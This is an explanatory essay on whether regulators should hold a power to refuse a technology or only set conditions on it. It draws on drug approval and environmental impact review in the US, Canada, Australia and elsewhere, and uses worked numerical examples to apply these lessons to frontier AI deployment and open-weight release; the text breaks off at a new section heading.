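# Refusing a technology or setting conditions on it: what other regimes show about frontier AI

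## What is the difference between asking whether to deploy a technology and asking how?

Some laws regulate a technology by requiring permission. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the FDA can refuse. Other laws set conditions, such as allowing a factory to run as long as its emissions stay under a limit. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have mostly chosen conditions for artificial intelligence (AI). Whether conditions are enough for the most capable AI models is partly a question about AI and partly an older question about what authorities gain from the power to refuse and how often they use it.

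### Two questions and a test

The *whether question* is whether the law should allow a technology, product or use at all. The *how question* is what conditions and safeguards should apply, given that people will use it. In practice, people confuse the two, because a long negotiation over labels, tests and inspections can look like a decision about whether to allow a product, even when none of the negotiators has the authority to stop it.

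Deciding whether to deploy a technology requires a *power to refuse*, meaning legal authority to keep it out of use even if its maker accepts every condition on offer, such as more testing, a warning label, on-site inspectors and compulsory insurance. A decision-maker without that power can only decide how the technology is deployed. Accepting a condition is different from meeting a standard, though. A drug company can agree to print any warning the FDA wants, but that agreement does not make up for a trial in which the drug did not work.

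Much of the law on how to deploy a technology is what lawyers call *risk regulation*, which accepts an activity and tries to reduce the expected harm, typically through assessment and mitigation. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) described American and European lawmakers converging on this approach for AI, and argued that it assumes people will adopt the technology despite its harms. Kaminski borrows the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's word "techno-correctionist" for the habit of repairing a system so that people can use it, without first considering whether they should. She grants that risk regulation may fit AI well enough in many ways, but argues that legislators who choose it have already decided, knowingly or not, whether the technology should be deployed.

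### Six features of a refusal

Regimes that can refuse differ a good deal from one another, and six features account for most of the difference.

| Feature | What it settles | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | What the law allows while nobody has made a decision | Use is lawful until an authority forbids it, or unlawful until an authority permits it |
| Burden of proof | Who must produce the evidence, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | The maker, the regulator, or an objector |
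| Standard | What the evidence has to show | A numerical limit, a balance of benefit over risk, a completed study |
| Decision-maker | Who gives the answer | An agency, a minister, a legislature, a court |
| Object | What the refusal covers | A product, a class of products or activities, a use, a transfer to certain recipients |
| Ending | How the refusal stops | New evidence, an expiry date, repeal, a court ruling |

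The default and the burden of proof matter most when too little is known about a technology's risks, as is normal when it is new. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a product injures people. The product stays on sale if use is lawful until the regulator proves harm, but stays off the market if use is unlawful until the maker proves safety. Delay helps the maker under the first rule and hurts it under the second. Kaminski notes that the United States bans medicines and nuclear reactors by default, and that the responsible agency lifts the ban only once it judges the technology safe enough. She treats these regimes as precautionary, and thinks the difference between precaution and ordinary risk regulation is how each handles uncertainty.

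*The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, objects that a prohibitive default, which it calls "permissioned innovation," suppresses trial and error and so risks forgoing growth and improvements in welfare. This objection is stronger where mistakes are small and reversible than where the first serious mistake can't be undone, and much of the argument about AI is over which of these situations it presents.

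The standard can conceal a decision about whether to deploy. Kaminski describes regulators who had to decide what animal studies of food carcinogens implied for humans. They settled on a conversion factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but was a policy decision. A different factor would have let different substances through. Standards without numbers give the decision-maker more discretion. Checking a chemical against a permitted level is much easier than checking that a developer has made an AI system fair.

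Refusals differ in what they cover. A medicines regulator typically turns down one product at a time, a *moratorium* is a temporary refusal of a whole class of activity, and export controls forbid transfers to particular recipients while leaving the product lawful at home. Refusals also differ in how they end. A rejected applicant may come back with better data, an *emergency order* (a time-limited government order against an imminent danger) lapses unless renewed, and a statutory ban with no expiry date lasts until the legislature repeals it.

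### Having the power and using it

A regime can have the legal power to refuse a technology without ever using it, and it can block a technology without having that power. Environmental impact review requires an agency to study a project and publish the effects. The agency can then approve the project whatever the study finds, but projects are sometimes abandoned during a long review. A strict enough condition also has the same effect as a refusal. In data protection law, Kaminski counts among the European Union's possible bans some that no article of the law states but that its other provisions create in effect.

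A city could let any company fly delivery drones over its streets if the company shows that its drones injure fewer than one person per billion flight hours. On paper, this is only a condition. But even with no injuries, a company would need about three billion flight hours to establish that rate with 95 percent confidence, which would take a fleet of 1,000 drones flying day and night more than 340 years, so nobody would fly. The official who handles applications could not refuse a company that met the standard. The city council had the power to refuse and used it when it chose the number. Unlike an open ban, though, the condition would let companies fly if somebody found an accepted way to prove the rate sooner, whether or not the council had changed its mind.

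Suppose a national board licenses pesticides. By statute it can reject any application for any reason it can justify, and in twenty years it has approved all 400 that reached it. The board passes the test because it could say no, but the count of refusals doesn't show whether that power has any effect. The board may approve everything without much scrutiny, or manufacturers may drop their worst compounds before applying because they know it could reject them. Finding out would require looking at the applications that companies withdrew, rewrote or never filed.

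The test is harder to apply to a sedative that any hospital may buy but that the law forbids police to use in interrogations. The ban is one more condition on the manufacturer's permitted product, but it is also an outright refusal to the police, who could not get it lifted by offering to have a doctor present, record the interrogation on video and limit the dose. Both descriptions are correct, because the first concerns the product and the second concerns one use of it. We therefore have to specify what the authority would be refusing before we can apply the test.

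### What it means to deploy an AI model

An AI model comes into use in stages, and "deployment" can refer to any of them, whereas a medicine goes on sale on a particular day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, defines deployment as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings. It defines model release separately, as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems.

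The earliest stage of deployment is internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, once it is past development and doing real work. Such a system may write the company's code or help design its next model. It often has fewer safeguards than the public version and permissions no customer would get, such as launching training runs. Sometimes it runs in a "helpful-only" form that complies with any request. Outsiders don't learn any of this unless the company tells them.

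The next stage is limited access, in which selected customers or testers can use the model. After that comes public access, in which anyone can use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. In both cases the model usually stays on computers that the developer controls. In the last stage, the developer publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release more finely, into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. It describes a trade-off along this scale between concentrating power and mitigating risks.

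The stages of deployment matter to an authority with the power to refuse mainly because they determine how late it can do so. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, recommends starting with a hosted model and a few chosen users because the provider can then update or shut down every copy if a problem appears. An authority could order the same shutdown after release. Once people have downloaded the weights, it could at most forbid further distribution and use, so a refusal meant to keep the model out of circulation has to come before publication. An authority also cannot refuse a system in internal use if it does not know the system exists.

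Legal texts differ on which stage counts as deployment. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, found that "deploy" can in most cases be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines the word more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. Other duties in the law do cover internal use, as Kwon and Casper point out, though they apply to "extensive" use, which the law does not define. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

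A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence. This definition follows the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises by leading AI companies. Under it, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because competitors have overtaken it. Legislators tend to want something they can measure. SB 53 covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold is easy to check against a developer's records but would miss a very capable model trained with less computing. The choice of definition determines which models an authority can refuse. The United States government has not published its framework for testing new models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models it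 covers.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and no one can recall it. The term is broader than "open source". Bengio and colleagues explain that to call a model open source, a developer must also release other essential components, such as source code, training data and documentation, under terms that leave people free to use, study, modify and share the model. They note that specialists still disagree about which components are necessary.

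### Bodies that advise and bodies that decide

Governments also study technologies without deciding anything about them, which is called technology assessment. The best-known institution for this was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which served the US Congress from 1972 until Congress cut off its funding in 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, no single authoritative definition of technology assessment exists, but the 1972 act that created the OTA supplies a working one by requiring the office to give "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts of the applications of technology". Members of Congress wanted the office because they depended on the executive branch for technical advice, often from the officials whose programmes they were supposed to judge.

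The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies at the request of congressional committees, its board of six senators and six representatives, or its director in consultation with the board. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents, but neither it nor the office could keep any technology out of use, and the office made no recommendations. Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* describes the office's job as comparing policy approaches and leaving the value choices to legislators, and reports that its studies took 18 months on average. Critics complained that the office was slow, and a central argument for closing it was that it duplicated other agencies' work.

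Congress never repealed the 1972 act, and members have tried repeatedly to bring the office back. The latest bill, H.R. 10946, dates from late October 2026 and cites AI among its reasons. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill specifies no funding and would require a new Congressional Office of Technology to answer questions within two weeks. Like the old office, the new one would report and advise.

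The FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, also assess technologies, but they do so to reach a decision, and this gives them more access to evidence. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the FDA before and during testing. A company has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell a drug, whereas no company ever needed the OTA's consent to sell anything.

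## What is the power to refuse worth?

An authority that can refuse a product has one more option than an authority that can only set conditions. The extra option is worth having only if refusal is sometimes the best choice and the authority can tell when it is.

### Free use, conditions or refusal

Suppose using a new product brings a benefit of 100 and has a probability *p* of causing a harm of 1,500, both measured in the same unit, such as money or years of healthy life. Conditions on its use, such as inspections and training, reduce the benefit by 10, to 90, and the harm by 60 percent, to 600. Refusing the product brings no benefit and no harm, so refusal is worth zero.

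On average, then, free use is worth 100 − 1,500*p*, and use under conditions is worth 90 − 600*p*. The conditions reduce expected harm by 900*p* but also reduce the benefit by 10, so free use is best when *p* is below about 1.1 percent. Use under conditions is best from there up to 15 percent. Above 15 percent, refusal is best because the expected harm under conditions, 600*p*, exceeds the benefit of 90.

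| Probability of harm | Free use | Use under conditions | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 | 84 | 0 | Free use |
| 10% | −50 | 30 | 0 | Conditions |
| 30% | −350 | −90 | 0 | Refusal |

At 10 percent, conditions turn a loss of 50 into a gain of 30, and a regulator with no power to refuse does as well as one that has it. At 30 percent, the same conditions prevent 270 points of expected harm but still leave a net loss of 90, which a regulator that can only set conditions has to accept.

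The 15 percent threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If the conditions removed 90 percent of the harm, refusal would be best only above 60 percent. Doubling the benefit to 200 would put the threshold at about 32 percent, and making the harm ten times larger would lower it to 1.5 percent. So two people can agree on how likely a product is to cause harm and still disagree about refusing it, because one of them expects more benefit from the product or trusts the safeguards more.

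### Telling products apart

Regulators seldom know *p* for the product they are reviewing. Suppose half of all applications are for sound products and half are for dangerous ones, and the two look alike from outside. Sound products have a *p* of 10 percent and are worth 30 under conditions, while dangerous products have a *p* of 30 percent and are worth −90. Approving everything under conditions gives an average of −30, and refusing everything gives zero. A regulator who could tell the two kinds apart perfectly would approve only the sound products, for an average of 15 across all applications.

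An imperfect test might lead the regulator to refuse 80 percent of the dangerous products but also 20 percent of the sound ones. If five of every ten applications are sound, the regulator approves four of them, for a gain of 120, and one of the five dangerous ones, for a loss of 90. The net gain is 30, or 3 per application. If eight of the ten were sound, the net gain per application would be much higher with the same test.

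| Policy | Half sound, half dangerous | 80% sound, 20% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything under conditions | −30 | 6 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse on the imperfect test | 3 | 15.6 |
| Refuse exactly the dangerous products | 15 | 24 |

In the half-and-half mix, most of the value of the power to refuse comes from being able to refuse everything. That alone improves the result by 30, and the test adds only 3. If the test caught 70 percent of the dangerous products instead of 80, the regulator would average −1.5 and do better to ignore the test and refuse everything. In the 80/20 mix, approving everything is better than refusing everything, so a regulator without a test should never use its veto. The whole 9.6-point gain from having a veto therefore depends on the test.

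### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator with an imperfect test will make two kinds of mistakes. A *wrongful approval* lets through a product that should have stayed off the market, and a *wrongful refusal* keeps out or delays one that people should have had. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), use the statistical terms, Type I and Type II errors. In the calculation above, the loss is 90 from a wrongful approval and 30 from a wrongful refusal, so the regulator should accept up to three wrongful refusals to prevent one wrongful approval. The ratio would be different for a product with smaller harms or larger benefits.

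Carpenter and Ting give an example of each from medicine. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx worldwide after a trial found that patients taking it had twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes. In a controversial memorandum, the FDA epidemiologist David Graham attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to the drug. The other example is beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload and reached American patients late. William Wardell, a critic of the FDA, estimated that the delay of one of them, alprenolol, had caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the estimate plausible but note that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method, and they knew of no later study that had confirmed or refuted it.

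The weaker evidence for the second example is typical. Doctors can sometimes trace an injury to a drug, but hardly anyone can name a patient who died because a drug was still under review. Carpenter and Ting ran their own statistics only on wrongful approvals. Most drugs that other countries approve eventually win approval in the United States too, so outright wrongful refusals are too rare there to analyse, and nobody knows which good drugs every regulator has turned down. Researchers can try to measure delay instead. Because the public is much more likely to find out about wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals, a regulator that worries about its reputation has some reason to refuse too much.

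### What makers do when they expect a possible refusal

The calculation so far assumes that the same products arrive whatever the regulator does. Carpenter and Ting drop that assumption. In their model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and can pay for experiments whose results both see. After each result, the firm can apply for approval, run another experiment or give up. The regulator can only approve or reject, and its standard is higher than the firm's because a barely effective drug may still be profitable.

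Firms with the most promising products and early results tend to apply first, while others withdraw or keep testing in the hope of a better record. The regulator can therefore get acceptable products from a pool it would have rejected as a whole. But it cannot screen out products that fall just short of its standard, because their makers still find it worthwhile to apply. It still approves some products it should reject and rejects some it should approve.

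The effect can be large. If the prospect of refusal persuades three quarters of the makers of dangerous products in the half-and-half mix not to apply, 80 percent of the remaining applications are for sound products. Counted with unsubmitted products as zero, the same imperfect test now yields 9.75 per original product, more than three times as much as before. A board that rarely refuses anything can therefore still do a lot of good. But if a quarter of the makers of sound products gave up as well, perhaps because they couldn't afford the experiments, the figure would fall to 6.75.

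In American drug development, much of the sorting happens before the regulator decides anything. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records on 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials, and companies had submitted only 2,789 of them, or 16.7 percent, to the FDA. We can't tell from this how many submissions the FDA's power to refuse deterred, because some of the other drugs were still in development, and companies have their own reasons to drop a drug that doesn't work or wouldn't sell.

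A veto can also improve the evidence. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains that firms have reason to run more experiments when the regulator's bar is higher than their own. A company that hopes to release more products also has reason to behave well, because the same agency will decide on those too. Carpenter leaves open whether the extra testing is worthwhile, which depends partly on how much the public gains from the results.

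### Waiting for more information

The calculation assumes that the regulator makes one final decision, but in practice it can often wait, and waiting is sometimes worth a lot. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knows what it would be worth preserved. Development is permanent, whereas a decision to preserve can be changed later. If people will learn more in the meantime, preservation therefore has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines this *quasi-option value* as the gain in information from delaying an irreversible commitment.

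Suppose a product has an 80 percent chance of being sound and a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and approving it now under conditions is worth 6 on average. If another year of trials would show for certain which it is, the regulator could wait and approve it only if it was sound. Waiting would then be worth 24 on average, minus any loss from the delay. The difference of 18 is the quasi-option value, and waiting is the better choice as long as the loss from the delay is smaller than that. This holds even if the regulator is not especially afraid of risk.

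The argument works only if the commitment is hard to undo and somebody learns something by waiting. If the regulator could approve the product at once, learn just as much and withdraw it before any harm occurred, it would get the 24 without waiting. It clearly could not do this with published model weights. If a danger appears only when millions of people use a product, nobody learns about it during a year without users, and the benefits of that year are lost.

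The argument can also count against regulation. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, as when people must buy equipment that has only one use. Carpenter thinks rules for AI may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, and sees option value in trying some.

### Acting too early or too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the *dilemma of control*, which explains why the timing is so difficult. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but people know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). One reason control gets harder, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that people and institutions adjust to a technology as it spreads, and those with an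 interest in keeping it resist attempts to restrict it.

In the half-and-half mix, deciding on an early test and waiting to act can both be worse than a ban, which gives zero. If an early test leads the regulator to refuse only 60 percent of the dangerous products and 40 percent of the sound ones, the average is −9. If the regulator instead approves everything under conditions and withdraws the dangerous products after they have done half their net damage, the average is −7.5. In the 80/20 mix, the early test gives 7.2 and late withdrawal gives 15, almost as much as the better test in the table. Acting late is a reasonable policy when most products are sound and withdrawal still works.

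Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma rather than concluding that society had to choose one horn or the other. Those listed by Genus and Stirling include keeping several technical options open, making technologies less sensitive to error and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched. For example, a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one that depends on a few very large ones. These remedies are mostly conditions on how a technology develops, and they can make a later refusal possible.

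### What delay costs

The imperfect test in the table is free and instant, but real reviews take money and time. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure both for American drug law. If review subtracted 4 points per product in the half-and-half mix, the regulator would do better by refusing everything. If it subtracted 10 points per product in the 80/20 mix, the regulator would do better by approving everything under conditions.

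A slower review isn't always more accurate. After a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, approval times fell. Carpenter and Ting found signs that the faster reviews were associated with fewer wrongful approvals, though the result was statistically significant on only one of their two measures. They warn that other changes in the same years, such as better technology for detecting hazards, could explain the result.

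Perhaps the largest claim about the harm from delay concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the terms used above, the benefit he describes is large enough to raise the threshold for refusal a long way. In many cases, though, he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

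The conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom says in a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the perspective of simply minimising existential risk, and he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's calculation counts, and he worries that AI may kill him before he turns 65.

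### The precautionary principle

Much of the law on new technologies deals with uncertainty through the *precautionary principle*, the idea that a lack of proof of harm shouldn't prevent protection against it. A weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Declaration that environmentalists issued at a 1998 meeting, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

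*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) describes four versions of the principle that the law professor Richard Stewart distinguished. Under the mildest, uncertainty should not rule out regulation. Another requires a margin of safety, and a third requires the best available technology unless the activity's supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. All three can allow the activity to go ahead. Only the fourth, the prohibitory version, bans an activity that might cause substantial harm until its supporters show that the risk is negligible.

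Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He calls it "literally paralyzing", because refusing a technology also creates risks, and the principle would forbid those too. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays their access to good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water could make public supplies so expensive that people dig private wells that contain more arsenic. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. For instance, they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and tend to think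 of nature as safe.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein chose an extreme definition of the principle that few people hold. On Sachs's definition, a product that poses a serious threat should be presumed to need regulation unless its maker overcomes that presumption. The legislature decides how much risk is tolerable, and the maker does not have to prove that there is none. The legislature could even ask the maker to show that the benefits exceed the costs. Sachs points out that American law has worked this way for decades without paralysis, in approving medicines and pesticides and in issuing permits for large sources of air pollution and for hazardous waste sites.

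Sachs has the stronger argument about paralysis. Under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the maker, the maker loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so the regulator can still decide. But whether the maker should lose depends on the trade-offs Sunstein describes. In the calculation above, if no test can separate sound products from dangerous ones, refusing them all is best when more than a quarter are dangerous, and approving them all under conditions is best when fewer are. Sachs himself would not apply the strong principle to every risk. With a new technology, nobody may know whether the dangerous share is above or below that threshold, and with AI, Carpenter doubts that anyone can yet list the possible harms, let alone attach probabilities to them.

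*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) agrees with Sunstein that regulation causes harms as well as reducing risk. For emerging technologies, including AI, it recommends that regulators normally start with rules that they review and revise as they learn. This approach can fail for extreme risks, because revising a rule after the first disaster is too late if the rule was needed to prevent that disaster. The paper treats extreme risks separately, and advises governments to specify the worst outcomes and plan for them before there is any sign of them.

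## Can environmental impact review stop a project?

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) became law in 1970, and well over 100 countries now have some form of environmental impact review. The American version is a *procedural review*, which requires an agency to publish a study but does not dictate what the agency decides. Other countries attach the study to a permit that a minister or an agency can deny. Officials in those countries deny very few permits, and people disagree about whether this is because review is weak or because problems are caught early.

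### How the Act works

NEPA applies only to federal agencies. An agency must write a full study when it proposes a "major" action that would significantly affect the environment. Building a dam can count, and so can giving a private company a permit, land or money. The Act doesn't cover a private project that needs nothing from the federal government. It also doesn't cover actions over which the agency has no discretion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. Agencies can also exclude categories of action that normally do little harm. An agency that isn't sure whether the effects would be significant first writes a shorter environmental assessment, and can stop there if it finds that they would not be.

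The full study is called an *environmental impact statement*. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (Schiff and Yates, 2025) sets out what the Act requires it to contain. The agency must describe the project's foreseeable effects, any unavoidable harms if it went ahead, and any irreversible commitment of resources. It must also compare a reasonable range of alternatives. One of these is normally "no action", which for a private project usually means denying the permit. So the agency has to consider, at least on paper, whether the project should go ahead.

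The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, publishes a final version and then decides. It can approve the project as proposed, approve a smaller or modified version, or refuse it by choosing no action. Its authority to refuse comes from a statute other than the one that requires the review, such as the one under which the Forest Service manages the national forests.

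Opponents can then sue. They often argue that the agency failed to write a required study, misjudged how serious the effects were, or ignored relevant information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. Judges check whether the agency acted reasonably and took what they call a "hard look" at the consequences. Until December 2026, a court that found a serious gap could cancel the approval while the agency fixed the study. The agency could then approve the same project again.

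### A ski resort and a railway

The Supreme Court described the Act's limits most plainly in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. A company wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in a national forest in Washington State, and needed a Forest Service permit. In its study, the Service compared five levels of development, from none to a resort with 16 lifts for 10,500 skiers at a time. It estimated that development in the valley might shrink the local mule deer herd by 15 percent, but the state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50 percent. The Service chose the second-largest version, for 8,200 skiers, and four organisations challenged the decision.

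An appeals court sided with them. It held that NEPA required the Service to work out how it would protect the deer before it granted the permit, and to analyse the worst case if it couldn't get good enough information about the herd. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones. The Service could lawfully have issued the permit even if the valley lost all its deer, he wrote, provided that it had studied and disclosed the effects first.

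NEPA therefore imposes no burden of proof like the one that keeps an untested medicine off the market. If the evidence about the deer is inconclusive, the agency has to report what is known and what isn't, and may then approve the resort.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court went further. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railway lines, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in 2021. Eagle County, in Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 an appeals court cancelled the approval, mainly because the Board had not analysed the effects of extra oil drilling in Utah and extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

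The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that the Board had to study the railway but didn't have to study separate projects such as oil wells and refineries, and that courts must give agencies substantial deference on a study's scope and detail. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* notes that, under the ruling, a court doesn't always have to cancel an approval while the agency fixes the study, even if the study broke the law.

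The Board could refuse a railway under railway law, but not under NEPA. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) recounts that the appeals court read railway law as letting the Board deny an application if the line's environmental harm outweighed its transport benefits. The court therefore thought the Board should have studied the harm from the oil the line would carry. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the Supreme Court's result but not its reasoning, thought the Board could not reject a railway over harm done by the products it would carry, and so had no duty to study that harm.

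In her view, the limits on an agency's power to refuse also limit what it has to study. The majority's approach is looser, but under it agencies also don't have to study separate projects that they have no authority over. This seriously weakens the hope that a duty to study will make up for a missing power to refuse, because the agency with the least authority over a harm may also have the least obligation to investigate it.

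### Shorter and faster studies

Federal agencies had already begun to cut back their environmental reviews. For almost fifty years, the White House Council on Environmental Quality had issued common rules for how agencies apply NEPA. In February 2025 it withdrew all of them and told each agency to write its own. Its guidance, which Kranz and Perls summarise, urged agencies to take a narrow view of which actions need review and to invite public comment only where the law requires it. The Department of the Interior created a procedure to finish full impact statements for certain energy projects in 28 days, instead of the two years ordinarily allowed.

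Kranz and Perls doubt that this will speed everything up, because opponents who have lost their chance to comment may sue or resist in other ways. At the time, opponents could still ask a court to stop the project.

### Countries where the assessment can end in a refusal

In many other systems, the assessment is part of an application for consent, and whoever decides on the application can deny it.

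| System | Who decides after the assessment | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| United States (NEPA) | The agency that builds, funds or permits the project | None in NEPA, though another statute may supply one |
| Canada | The environment minister or the cabinet | Significant adverse effects that the public interest does not justify |
| Australia | The federal environment minister | Unacceptable effects on matters of national importance, such as threatened species |
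| South Africa | Usually a provincial environment department | The department's judgment of the project's effects |
| European Union | The national or local authority that grants development consent | National law, plus a strict test for protected habitats |

Environmental impact review can stop a project. In 2023, Australia's environment minister refused a coal mine planned near the Great Barrier Reef, the first coal mine refused under the national environment act. The minister was not obliged to approve the mine, whatever the company offered.

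European law has two different rules about what an authority must do with an environmental study, so two projects with similar studies may be decided differently. The directive on environmental impact assessment requires authorities to take the study into account and to give reasons if they refuse consent, but doesn't tell them when to refuse. Under the Habitats Directive, which protects certain wildlife sites, an authority may approve a project only if it is certain that the project will not damage the site, so it must normally refuse if any doubt remains. It can still approve the project if there is no alternative, the public interest is overriding, and the government compensates for the damage elsewhere.

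A government can also keep the environmental review but remove the power to refuse a project. Under the Building Canada Act of 2025, the Canadian cabinet can list a project as in the national interest. The law then treats the findings needed for the project's federal permits as already made in its favour, and the remaining review is about conditions. The cabinet therefore decides whether the project goes ahead before much of the evidence is in.

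### What a 95 percent approval rate means

Officials rarely refuse projects even where they have the power to. Orenstein (2018) reviewed Canada's federal registry in *The Fate of Projects*, a study for the Canada West Foundation, which is a think tank that favours resource development. The government had approved 57 of the 60 projects that had completed an assessment under the law then in force. Assessors had found significant adverse effects in 11 of the 60, and the government approved eight of those because it judged the effects "justified in the circumstances".

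These figures imply that all three refusals were among the 11 projects with a finding of significant harm. The government approved every project without one. The finding clearly made a difference, but the government still approved eight of the 11.

The 95 percent figure also leaves out 21 projects that their developers withdrew before any decision. Review stopped three of the 81 projects (4 percent) if it caused none of these withdrawals, and 24 (30 percent) if it caused them all. The actual share is somewhere between the two, because developers withdrew for different reasons. Orenstein attributes the withdrawal of a gas export terminal in British Columbia to changes in the market and the withdrawal of a chromite mine in Ontario to logistics, but frustration with the regulatory process was at least part of the reason the Energy East pipeline ended.

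Even the wider range misses projects that developers redesigned, or never proposed because they expected a refusal. Orenstein thinks a high approval rate should be expected, since an assessment gives the developer time to work with the agencies and communities affected to find and fix problems. Carpenter and Ting describe the same sorting for medicines, and it is plausible here too. Measuring it would require comparing the projects that companies first proposed with the versions that governments approved. The changes may be modest. For the ski resort, the Forest Service chose a version with as many lifts as the largest one and about a fifth fewer skiers.

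Fonseca and Gibson (2021), in *Why are projects rarely rejected in environmental impact assessments?*, reviewed the rules that officials must follow in Canada and Brazil, then analysed the review reports on five Canadian and seven Brazilian projects that had been rejected. Reviewers in both countries relied on qualitative reasoning. Their reasons for recommending rejection included the severity of the physical and biological effects, the sensitivity of the location and the values of the community.

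The study explains how officials justify rejections better than it explains why rejections are so rare. It covers only 12 projects, all of them rejected, so the reports can't show whether approved projects had equally serious problems. Fonseca and Gibson also don't know how much the reviewers' recommendations influenced the final decisions. If a minister can set aside a reviewer's advice for political reasons, the written criteria may explain little about the outcome. Fonseca and Gibson call for authorities to make these decisions more transparently and rigorously.

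Refusals are even harder to study in South Africa. For *The contribution of EIA to decision making*, a researcher spent 12 months asking provincial departments and consultants for refusals and obtained only 17. Some provinces had never issued one, and the authorities kept a database of the projects they authorised but not of those they refused. Only one of the 17 refusals rested purely on procedure. Authorities based the others on substantive reasons such as location, loss of biodiversity or conflict with land-use plans. This counts against the common belief that authorities turn down applications mostly for bad paperwork.

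This evidence doesn't support the claim that assessment never matters, at least in Canada. But the claim that it removes most bad projects early is also unproven, and it is hard to test where a regime doesn't record its refusals and withdrawals.

### Delay as an unofficial veto

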